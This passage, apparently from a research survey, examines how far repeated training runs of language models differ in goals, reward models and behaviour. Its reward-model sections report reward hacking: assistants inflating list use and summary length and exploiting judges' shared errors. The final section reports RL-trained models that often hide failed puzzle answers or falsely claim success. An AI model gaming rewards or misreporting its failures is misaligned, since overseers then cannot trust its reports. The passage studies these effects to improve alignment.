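| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

On the first three tests, the scores varied much less than the prediction in the last column, so the runs must have succeeded and failed on many of the same questions. In mathematics, which these models could barely do, the variation was close to the prediction. Either luck largely determined which few problems a run solved, or some runs were slightly better at mathematics overall. With only ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter.

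Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight different random seeds. Accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points on a test of predicting a passage's last word, and by 8 or 9 points on two tests of finding facts in documents. Runs with the same data order again varied substantially. These figures look larger than those of Madaan and colleagues partly because they are gaps between the best and worst runs rather than standard deviations. With eight runs, a gap of 3 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 point.

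Runs with similar average scores can still differ in a particular skill. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs with 3 billion weights had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5, but their grammar test scores differed by up to 1.6 points. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), which used three seeds at 3.1 billion weights, notes that pretraining comparisons at this scale rarely use independent seeds.

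The ten runs with 7 billion weights appear to be the largest published case of repeated pretraining. Leading models are far larger. Madaan and colleagues also tested publicly available models, the largest of which already had 236 billion weights in 2024, about 34 times as many.

Developers of the strongest current models seldom disclose how large those models are, so computing time is a better way to compare them. By the figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small training run for a leading model would use 20,000 chips for two weeks, or 6.7 million chip-hours. That is about 440 times as much as one of the 7-billion-weight runs, and newer chips do more work per hour.

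### What next-word agreement implies about goals

Fehlauer and colleagues point out that if language models learned the distribution of their training text perfectly, every run would give the same probabilities. That agreement would be guaranteed only for text that the distribution covers, so even ever larger models might not become interchangeable. The held-out text in the divergence study came from the same collection as the training text, so the comparison could not expose underspecification. An agent may have to choose between two aims in a situation unlike anything in that collection.

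Even when such situations occur in the data, an average can hide how differently two runs handle them. Suppose two runs give identical predictions on 99,999 out of every 100,000 tokens. On the remaining token, an AI agent is about to report a mistake or conceal it, and one run gives "report" a probability of 0.99 while the other gives it 0.01. The divergence on that token is about 4.5, but the average over all 100,000 is 0.000045. A random sample of 4,662 tokens would have less than a 5 percent chance of including such a token.

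Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that models trained on exactly the same data can be told apart by the text they write, and that a different random seed can be enough to make them distinguishable. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) attributes one such fingerprint to the initial weights, which make an untrained network favour certain tokens. Traces of these preferences remain detectable throughout later training.

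Training can erase other effects of the starting point. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the initial weights in image classifiers. This changed accuracy by as much as 26.5 percentage points with plain gradient descent and small steps, but by only about 4 points with Adam and similar optimisers under the same conditions. Models can therefore keep a lasting fingerprint and still perform nearly equally well. The fingerprint is also closer to a difference in style than in goals, since a preference for certain tokens need not change what a model tries to achieve.

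The goals of two base models are hard to compare because a base model has no single goal. It can continue a villain's speech as the villain and a nurse's notes as the nurse, because it learned to predict both kinds of text. Models from two runs could portray each character identically but differ in how often they produce each one when the text doesn't specify the character. For example, if a story introduces an AI system without describing it, one model might portray the system as honest in 80 percent of its continuations and the other in 60 percent.

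That difference would add about 0.09 to the divergence at the point where the story reveals the system's character, less than in the example with the door and the letter. It could still matter to a developer. Post-training turns the base model into a particular assistant, and a small difference in the starting mixture might make one character easier to bring out than another. Comparing base models on ordinary text cannot show whether this happens, because some effects of the pretraining seed may appear only after fine-tuning.

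## How much of the pretraining seed survives fine-tuning

A difference between two pretraining runs could stay hidden until someone fine-tunes both models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models that differed only in their seed, then fine-tuned them all on the same new task. The models had learned the pretraining data about equally well, but only a few could apply the new task to cases left out of fine-tuning. This difference is in ability, so it bears on goals only by showing how much of the pretraining seed's effect can survive identical later training.

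### A world of 5,175 cities

Yang and Park adapted a set-up from Park's *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026). A program takes the positions of 5,175 cities on a flat map, computes seven kinds of geometric fact about them and writes each fact as a line of text. For example, "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728" gives the distance between two cities. The text identifies each city only by a code and never gives its coordinates, so a model must infer where the cities lie to answer new questions.

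Each model was a six-layer network that trained for 656,000 steps. The seed determined its initial weights and the order of its data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned it to give the angle between two lines, each running from one city to another. In every fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test questions mixed the two groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle. Guessing at random would score 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10.

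The final pretraining losses of all 278 models were within 5 percent of each other, but their scores on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park sorted the models into four tiers. They also fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, changing only the order of the fine-tuning data.

| Tier | Score on mixed questions | Models | Lowest and highest score over 14 fine-tuning seeds |
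|---|---|---|---|
| Super | 0.40 or more | 3 | 0.336 and 0.446 (one model) |
| Good | 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 | 0.315 and 0.355 (one model) |
| Boundary | 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 | 0.093 and 0.347 (three models) |
| Bad | 0.205 or less | 216 | 0.049 and 0.098 (two models) |

The scores are slightly inflated because each is a model's best at any point in fine-tuning. Two good models that Yang and Park tracked to the end of fine-tuning had slipped to between 0.25 and 0.27.

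Among the seven models, the pretraining seed accounted for 90 percent of the variance in scores. That figure is probably too high for models in general, because Yang and Park picked the seven to cover all the tiers. When they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models with ten seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74 percent.

Ordinary tests would not have identified the lucky models. The median model answered 89 percent of familiar questions correctly, and many that failed on mixed questions did just as well. Pretraining loss was a poor guide too. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were good or super, about as many as expected among 27 chosen at random. Allen-Zhu also warns that how well a model predicts text is an unreliable sign of what it can do.

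Yang and Park also compared snapshots of the runs, taken when each run first reached the same loss. The fastest run reached it about a third of the way through pretraining. They fine-tuned 266 of these snapshots, and the scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. A run's score at that point correlated at 0.84 with its score after full pretraining, so a developer could often spot an unlucky run early by fine-tuning a snapshot.

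### Initial weights and data order

Yang and Park tested which part of the seed makes a run score well by combining the initial weights of each of ten runs with the data order of every other, which gave 90 new pretraining runs. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). The initial weights of the best original run averaged only 0.15 with other data orders, and its data order averaged only 0.18 with other initial weights. The best new combination scored 0.36, higher than either of the two runs it came from (0.30 and 0.25).

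A run's score therefore seems to depend on the particular combination of initial weights and data order. Each combination ran only once, so the individual scores are uncertain, but the grid suggests that a developer can get another chance at a good score by changing either one. *Pre-training under infinite compute* supports this. Averaging the predictions of several models usually improves them, because the models make partly different errors, and varying only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of that benefit.

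### Copying a lucky model's map

Yang and Park suspected that the lucky models had formed a better internal map of the cities. A network's *representation* of a city is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces when the network processes the city's code. They used the 128 numbers from the fifth layer.

A separate version of the experiment tested whether a good map would be enough. Feeding each city's true coordinates into the network throughout pretraining and fine-tuning raised the average score on mixed questions from 0.17 to 0.90. When the coordinates were shuffled, so that every city had a fixed but wrong position, the score stayed at 0.17.

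Next they tried to move a map from one model to another. They took a super model as the teacher and a bad one as the recipient, and added a term to the recipient's loss:

extra loss = ‖h(x) − h_teacher(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the recipient's fifth-layer representation of a text x, and h_teacher(x) is the teacher's. The term is zero when the two are identical. The recipient trained with this term first on ordinary pretraining text and then on the angle task. The teacher had never been trained on the angle task, so the recipient could not have learned the answers from it. Two bad models that had scored below 0.10 after ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.28 and 0.27 when trained this way.

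For comparison, Yang and Park trained the same two recipients to copy the teacher's next-token probabilities, using the same text and number of steps. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher fell from 0.06 to 0.03 for one recipient and from 0.10 to 0.02 for the other, but after fine-tuning, both scored only 0.07. Two models can make nearly the same predictions and still respond very differently to further training. This result also fits other evidence that training on a model's outputs passes on hidden traits only to models that share its base.

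The choice of teacher mattered. Yang and Park copied the representations of 274 models, one at a time, into a single bad recipient. When they fine-tuned the recipient with a penalty on changes to its representation, its score correlated at 0.70 with how well the teacher generalised. Any improvement is therefore unlikely to come from the copying procedure alone.

The same penalty helps explain how an unlucky model can do well on familiar questions. Fine-tuning without the penalty can distort the model's map until the model answers the training questions correctly. When the penalty was applied, accuracy on familiar questions ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and the models that did well on them tended to do well on mixed questions too.

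Fine-tuning also failed to join a map that pretraining had left in two pieces. Yang and Park pretrained some models on text that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, and none of 30 fine-tuned versions scored above 0.20. Further training on facts connecting the two groups of cities made no difference, but copying a representation from a model with a joint map raised one such model's score to 0.32.

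These interventions are strong evidence that the representation causes the difference, but they do not identify which of its properties matters. Simple geometric measures of the map barely predicted a model's score, and even models given copied maps scored far below the 0.90 reached with true coordinates.

### The check in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with the ten public pretraining runs of Pythia at 160 million weights and the ten at 410 million. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on statements of where each person lives and which country each city is in. For 240 of the people, they also included questions in the training text about which country the person lives in. They then tested the models on the same question for the other 160, which required combining two facts that the models had learned separately.

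Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones, with chance at 0.05. Each model had only one fine-tuning seed in this comparison, so some of the spread may be noise from fine-tuning. The copying experiments used four fine-tuning seeds each. Copying a strong model's representation raised the weakest smaller model's score from 0.22 to 0.40, while holding its own representation steady raised it to 0.26. Copying raised the weakest larger model's score from 0.28 to between 0.47 and 0.56. Copying representations helped only at layers near the output. Copying outputs again did little, even when teacher and recipient agreed on 92 to 96 percent of next tokens.

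One of the two larger teachers scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park chose it because it did well when they limited changes to its representation. A model can evidently have a useful representation that ordinary fine-tuning fails to use, so one fine-tuned version does not reveal everything about its base model.

### When the fine-tuning seed matters more

Earlier work on BERT seems to contradict these results. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues pretrained BERT with ten seeds at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each model five times per task. The fine-tuning seed caused two to eight times as much variance in individual predictions as the pretraining seed. At the largest size, two models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run disagreed on 8.6 percent of MNLI sentence pairs, and using different pretraining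 seeds raised this only to 10.1 percent.

That test used familiar kinds of sentence, but unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the contrast. Sellam and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models on ordinary MNLI sentences and on the HANS sentences where the word-overlap shortcut fails:

| Sentences | Disagreement with the same pretraining seed | Disagreement with different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
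| Ordinary MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| HANS, where the shortcut fails | 11.7% | 18.1% |

Disagreement nearly doubled on the unfamiliar sentences, but changing the pretraining seed multiplied it by about 1.55 in both rows, so the relative importance of the two seeds stayed the same.

The choice of measure probably matters more. A fine-tuning seed can flip many answers that were nearly tied, but these flips tend to cancel in an average over many questions, leaving the model's overall tendency. The pretraining seed can have the larger effect on that tendency, even in BERT. When Sellam and colleagues averaged five gender-bias scores for each pretraining seed, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the 0.05 they would expect if the pretraining seed made no difference. A goal is more like an overall tendency than a single answer, so this comparison is more relevant than one based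 on individual answers.

Larger models also keep tendencies from pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence a later estimate. They fine-tuned two base models, with 7 and 11 billion weights, on each of two datasets with three seeds. The resulting models' biases clustered by base model more than by fine-tuning data, though the clusters were loose. This shows that differences between base models can survive fine-tuning. It doesn't show that changing only the pretraining seed would create such differences, because the two base models had different architectures and pretraining data.

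*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared which requests 150 safety-trained models refused. The refusal patterns correlated at 0.98 between post-training seeds, 0.81 between pretraining seeds and 0.78 between data recipes. Reward models also differ more between pretraining seeds than between post-training seeds.

### Where to vary the seed

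A developer who wants several different models can save compute by pretraining once and fine-tuning many times. In Yang and Park's set-up, about 20 fine-tunings took as many steps as one pretraining run, but two fine-tunings of one randomly chosen base model had a correlation of 0.74. Suppose half of all models have a flaw in their goals, and the flaw depends on the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds in the same proportion. By the same arithmetic as for the uncertain recipe, five fine-tunings of one base model would all have the flaw about 35 percent of the time. Five separately pretrained models would all have it about 3 percent of the time, provided that chance, rather than the recipe, determines which models have it.

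Post-training can still change a tendency greatly if the developer changes the data instead of the seed. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a base model with 8 billion weights on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. As they raised the share of Democratic answers in the data from 0 to 100 percent, the model's score for siding with Democrats rose from 0.00 to 0.99. This was an easy case, since the data directly taught the opinions.

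Branching partway through pretraining would take less compute than starting again, but it may come too late to produce different representations. Park found that the city representations were essentially fixed after about the first 15 percent of training, while accuracy kept rising. If large models behave similarly, runs that branch after that point would mostly share the same representations, and branching earlier would save little compute.

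Late changes to pretraining data can leave differences that appear only after further fine-tuning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model and trained each on a different kind of text for a final stretch about 1 percent as long as its earlier training. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the copies scored within about a point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability. Identical preference tuning then cut the refusal rate for harmful requests by 32 points in the copy that had ended on web text, but by only 24 in the one that had ended on safety text. The effect almost disappeared when the final stretch was a few hundredths of a percent of earlier training. The copies differed in data, not seed, so changing only the seed late in pretraining might have a much smaller effect.

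A developer with a fixed budget would therefore get more variety from a few full pretraining runs with new seeds than from many fine-tunings of one base model. Even so, two models picked at random from Yang and Park's 278 would fall in the same tier 63 percent of the time, usually because both were bad.

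## Reward models trained on the same preferences

Reward models are easier to compare across runs than agents or chat assistants. A reward model outputs a single score for each answer, so a researcher can give two runs the same answers and compare the scores. With an agent or chat assistant, the researcher has to infer what the model favours from many choices.

To make a reward model, a developer usually takes a language model, replaces its next-token probabilities with a single output, and fine-tunes it on pairs of answers for which people have marked the one they prefer. Training adjusts the scores so that this formula predicts people's choices:

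P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that people prefer A. The prediction depends only on the difference, so one run could score every answer to a prompt ten points higher than another run and still make the same predictions. Anyone who compares raw scores across runs has to remove such offsets first.

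### Twenty-five runs

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built reward models on T5, a Google language model that is small and old by current standards. They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights), then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same data. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully to a user, and summarising news without factual errors. Pretraining stopped before using the whole text collection, so a new pretraining seed changed both the initial weights and the texts the model saw.

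The 25 runs were almost equally accurate on held-out examples. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4 percent on Reddit summaries and 69.2 percent on replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points.

The reward models agreed less on answers that one of them had picked. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. With the largest models, an average Reddit summary scored 0.67. The best of 64 scored 2.88 from the reward model that picked it, 2.63 from others from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 from those from different pretraining runs. Picking the highest score favours answers that the reward model happens to overrate, and models from the same pretraining run shared more of that overrating.

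Two reward models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary out of 64 in 43 percent of cases, and two from different pretraining runs did so in 26 percent. Random picks would match in 1.6 percent. Larger models did not agree more on this task. At the smallest size, the figures were 59 and 30 percent. Some of these disagreements must be between summaries that both models scored highly, so the figures overstate how much the models' preferences differ.

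More recent reward models also vary between runs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that a reward model's overall benchmark score varied by only about 0.011 across five seeds, while a measure of how well it resolved subtle preferences varied by 0.072. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) found substantial disagreement between ten reward models that shared one frozen network and differed only in a final layer of 2,048 weights. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers also varied, so the models differed by more than a constant offset. They could still rank every pair the same way, though, as they would if one model's scores were twice another's.

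### Why the pretraining seed gave more protection

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score by exploiting a reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. One defence is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines, for example by averaging them. The developer hopes that if one reward model scores an answer too highly, the others will not.

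Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five models from one pretraining run with ensembles of five from different pretraining runs. They used each to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, with the objective

average score − λ · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term is the divergence introduced earlier. It penalises the assistant for moving away from its starting point, and a smaller λ lets it move further. A larger T5 reward model then scored the finished assistants' replies:

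| Reward used in training | Smallest reward models, λ = 0.1 | Smallest reward models, λ = 0.025 | Largest reward models, λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.43 | −0.35 | 2.32 |
| Average of five from one pretraining run | 1.50 | 0.04 | 2.48 |
| Average of five from different pretraining runs | 1.51 | 1.22 | 2.55 |

With the smallest reward models, loosening the penalty made assistants much worse if they were trained on one reward model or on five from the same pretraining run, but only slightly worse if they were trained on five that had been pretrained separately. With the largest reward models, the three setups gave much closer results.

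The judge had been trained on the same preferences as the models it was judging, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences, as a judge, and found more reward hacking. In best-of-n selection, ensembles from different pretraining runs again did better on Reddit summaries, but on replies the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was not significant.

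The advantage probably arises because fine-tuned copies of one network start with the same representations. The experiment with 278 pretraining seeds showed how much these can affect later learning. If the representations do not distinguish a good answer from a superficially similar bad one, all five copies will probably confuse the two.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the standard formula for what averaging can achieve. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

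variance of the average error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five uncorrelated models cuts the variance to 0.2σ². If their correlation is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6σ², and averaging a hundred such models still leaves about 0.5σ². A developer with five such models would gain more from using less correlated models than from adding 95 similar ones.

### Errors that every member shared

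Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained models' outputs had drifted far from anything in the preference data, and found the same drifts whether they trained on the ensemble or on a single member:

- Assistants turned their replies into lists. About 8 percent of replies in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training on the ensemble, the share was roughly 50 percent.
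- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the post. People had shown only a slight preference for both.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and vague and left out numbers. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer to get wrong.

On the news task, the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues think every reward model led to the same simple strategy there. This resembles CoinRun, where the proxy goal was much easier to learn than the intended one.

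Eisenstein and colleagues explain why the ensembles did not detect these errors. Ensemble members tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad, but they can agree about inputs far from their training data because they all extrapolate the same way. Reinforcement learning can push an assistant's answers that far from the training data.

Comparing members' scores would not fix this. Suppose every member scores long summaries two points too high. The scores would be the same if long summaries really were two points better and every member were right. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can distinguish the two cases from the scores alone, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as human checks.

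Averaging more training runs does not correct a shared error either. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as a developer averages more training runs of a reward model, the result approaches that of training on the recipe's average score. The ensemble becomes as good as a perfect reward model if that average is right, but if the average overrates lists, the assistant will learn to write lists however many runs the developer adds.

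Using several language models as judges may not stop a model from exploiting errors the judges share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve school mathematics problems using rewards from an ensemble of models that judged its solutions. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the judges endorsed.

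### Llama, Gemma and the greatest thing ever

Accuracy and agreement do not show what a reward model favours. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined this in ten leading public reward models. Six are built on Meta's Llama 3 family of language models and four on Google's Gemma 2 family.

The researchers used 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing. They had each reward model score a list of words as answers, then ranked the words by score. Psychologists had already sorted the words into two groups. Words of *agency*, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, and words of *communion*, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships.

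On the question about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The difference was medium-sized. Among each model's ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

These ten models also differed in size, developer and preference data. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had compared the same ten and found that their similarity followed their positions on a public leaderboard much more closely than their base models. But three of the four Gemma-based models held the top three positions, which makes leaderboard position and base model hard to separate as explanations. One pair gives a cleaner comparison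 because a single developer trained both models on the same preferences. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to forms of "love", and the one built on Llama to forms of "freedom".

Christian and colleagues also looked for this difference in the language models on which the reward models were built. They took a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion, and ranked words by how likely each model was to produce them next. Agency words again ranked higher in Llama and communion words in Gemma. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions, so the difference existed before reward model training.

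### The implicit reward between two models

The difference between two language models can be written as a reward. This follows from the objective with the penalty λ, for which Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact solution. In that solution, the optimal model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's score.

p_trained(answer) = p_start(answer) · e^(score / λ) / Z

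Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

score = λ · ln(p_trained(answer) / p_start(answer)) + a constant

The right-hand side depends only on the two models' probabilities, so one can calculate it for any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other. The result is the *implicit reward*, the score that would turn the first model into the second if the first were trained on it.

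Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Gemma answers "Freedom" with probability 0.1 and "Love" with probability 0.6, while Llama gives them 0.3 and 0.2. With λ = 1 and the constant left out, the implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama is ln(0.3 / 0.1) = 1.1 for "Freedom" and ln(0.2 / 0.6) = −1.1 for "Love". Training Gemma to behave like Llama would be like rewarding it for answering "Freedom" and penalising it for answering "Love".

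The formula has a practical flaw. If a meaningless string has a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama, its implicit reward is 13.8, far more than that of "Freedom", although neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½ · (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

where p is the first model's probability and q the second's. In the example, "Freedom" now gets 0.22, "Love" gets −0.44, and the meaningless string gets almost exactly zero. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted score picked out all ten as the largest changes.

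Among 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score for the real Gemma and Llama, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, just above a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of models from the two families, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair. The gap tended to grow with model size. But the pairs reuse a much smaller number of models, so the 21 results are not independent.

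### How much preference data shrinks the gap

To rule out other explanations, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on the small Gemma and the small Llama, using identical preferences and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models' scores was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words. The gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and had not closed by the end.

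They also varied the amount of data, from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs drawn from a second dataset. More data shrank the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely offset the difference between the base models. The choice of dataset mattered little.

That figure does not carry over to other models. When the researchers started from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, the reward model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not shrink over 106,000 training pairs. Two public reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its preferences.

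The training method may have made the gap last longer in the controlled runs too. Christian and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and left the original network unchanged, which limits how far a model can move from its base. Full fine-tuning might close the gap with fewer preference pairs.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in language models trained on feedback. Their paper, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a psychological model of how people trade off competing aims in polite speech. The language models' values shifted a lot early in training, but the base model and pretraining data had a more lasting effect than the feedback dataset or the training method.

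### A new seed and a new base model are different changes

Eisenstein and colleagues changed the pretraining seed and kept the architecture, text collection and preferences the same. Llama and Gemma come from different companies and differ in their data, architecture, size, vocabulary and instruction training, any of which could account for the gap between them. Together, these results therefore don't show that a new pretraining seed can turn a model that favours love into one that favours freedom.

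Christian and colleagues contrast the lasting effect of a model family with the idiosyncratic differences that a random seed might produce. But they fixed the seeds in their training runs, so they could not measure how much the word rankings vary between seeds. There is some indirect evidence that the preference comes from the family rather than the seed. It appeared at every size they tested within each family, and models of different sizes have different initial weights. If the seed determined the preference, some sizes should have shown the opposite one. This argument is weaker if a developer trained its smaller models on the outputs of a larger one, because the smaller models could have inherited the larger one's preference.

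Eisenstein and colleagues showed that pretraining seeds change which answers a reward model picks, but did not show whether one run's picks consistently favor some value. They published all 15 of their pretrained models, so someone could train reward models from them and use those to rank the same words. If the reward models from the five seeds at one size differed much less than those from Llama and Gemma do, a developer who wants reward models with different values would have to change the recipe.

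### Whether a favourite word is a value

A high rank for "freedom" could reflect how common the word is. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that reward models tend to give common words higher scores, even after controlling for how positive the words are. Two base models trained on different text might therefore rank words differently without any difference in values.

When the question changed from the greatest thing ever to the worst, the difference between the two families reversed for agency and communion words. The Gemma-based models now ranked agency words higher than the Llama-based models did, and the Llama-based models ranked communion words higher. A model that simply scores agency words highly should rank them highly for both questions, so the reward models were responding to what the words mean in context. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked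 them higher as the greatest thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing, so those differences may have more to do with vocabulary than with values.

Consistent answers to 54 versions of one question fall well short of the test for goals used earlier, which requires competent choices in situations that training left open. Naming "freedom" as the greatest thing requires no trade-off between values. A more telling test would have a reward model score two full replies to someone who must choose between a promotion abroad and staying near a sick parent. Christian and colleagues note that their earlier search for high-scoring answers of several words found similar patterns, but those answers were at most about nine tokens long and did not weigh one value against another.

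Even a real preference in a reward model need not become a goal of the assistant trained on it. In CoinRun, the reward was exactly what the researchers intended, and the agents still learned to move to the right. But training can also greatly amplify a small preference, as it did with lists. Christian and colleagues infer from the highest-scoring words that the difference would show up in assistants, but they did not train any. Testing this would require training two assistants from the same starting model, one on each reward model, and comparing their advice.

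## Twenty reinforcement learning runs and whether the model admits failure

An assistant trained with a reward also does many things that don't affect the reward. Feng and colleagues studied whether a model admits that it has failed to solve a problem, which is one of these behaviors. They repeated one recipe 20 times. The models solved similar shares of their problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. Evan Hubinger, who had once expected repeated runs to learn much the same proxy goals, co-wrote the paper.

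### The task, the reward and the measure

The main task is an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. The model gets four numbers and a target, and has to reach the target using each number exactly once. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5, 18 and 19 and the target is 10, one solution is 5 × (3 − (19 − 18)). A program can check any answer exactly, so it is always clear whether the model failed.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 worked examples. In 865 of them, a search ended in a correct solution. In the other 135, the target could not be reached, and the text ended with an accurate report of the failure. After fine-tuning, the model admitted 68 percent of its failures. All 20 reinforcement learning runs started from this same fine-tuned model.

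That last stage took 300 steps. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of four puzzles. Only correct answers earned a reward, so a wrong answer earned nothing whether or not the model admitted it was wrong. The update then made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of its group of eight, and less likely if it scored below.

To test a finished model, the researchers had it answer 20 puzzles 24 times each and calculated

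admission rate = failed answers that admit the failure / all failed answers that came to an end

A program detected admissions by looking for phrases such as "unable to find" or "closest". In one example, a model wrote "No exact solution turned up in this search." In another, it gave an expression equal to 22 and stopped without comment. In a third, it wrote "13 − 3 = 10. Yes!" although it had left out the 19.

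The 20 test puzzles were ones on which the starting model had failed and said so, but this did not exaggerate the spread between runs, since admission rates on 80 other puzzles still ranged from 12 to 88 percent. The choice of which phrases count as an admission had a larger effect. With the broadest definition, the standard deviation across runs fell from 0.185 to 0.113, so part of the difference between runs is in how they word an admission.

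### Similar scores, different reports

Solve rates ranged from 34 to 49 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the standard deviation for admission rates. Runs that solved more puzzles were no more or less likely to admit their failures. The average admission rate was 63 percent, close to the model's rate before training, with ten runs above that starting rate and ten below. Because the increases and decreases largely cancelled out, the average alone would suggest that reinforcement learning had hardly affected honesty about failure.

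The runs diverged gradually, with a standard deviation of 0.061 at step 15, 0.139 at step 150 and 0.185 at step 300. A run's rank at step 150 barely predicted its rank at the end (correlation 0.14), so a developer could not have picked out the candid models halfway through. Yang and Park, by contrast, could often spot an unlucky pretraining run a third of the way through.

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and with a second task, finding the shortest path through a small grid:

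| Model and task | Runs | Failures admitted | Problems solved | Spread in admissions relative to spread in solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights, arithmetic | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% | 3.9 times |
| OLMo, 1 billion, arithmetic | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% | 7.5 times |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, shortest path | 20 | 0–99% | 46–61% | 7.9 times |
| Qwen, 7 billion, arithmetic | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% | 2.3 times |
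| Qwen, 32 billion, arithmetic | 8 | 6–63% | 30–62% | 2.2 times |

The two larger models are weaker evidence, because their runs also differed a good deal in how many puzzles they solved. The 32-billion-weight model was prompted to report failures rather than fine-tuned to do so, which shows that the spread doesn't depend on fine-tuning for that behaviour. The phrase list missed many of this model's admissions. After a correction based on reading samples, its admission rates range from 17 to 100 percent across runs.

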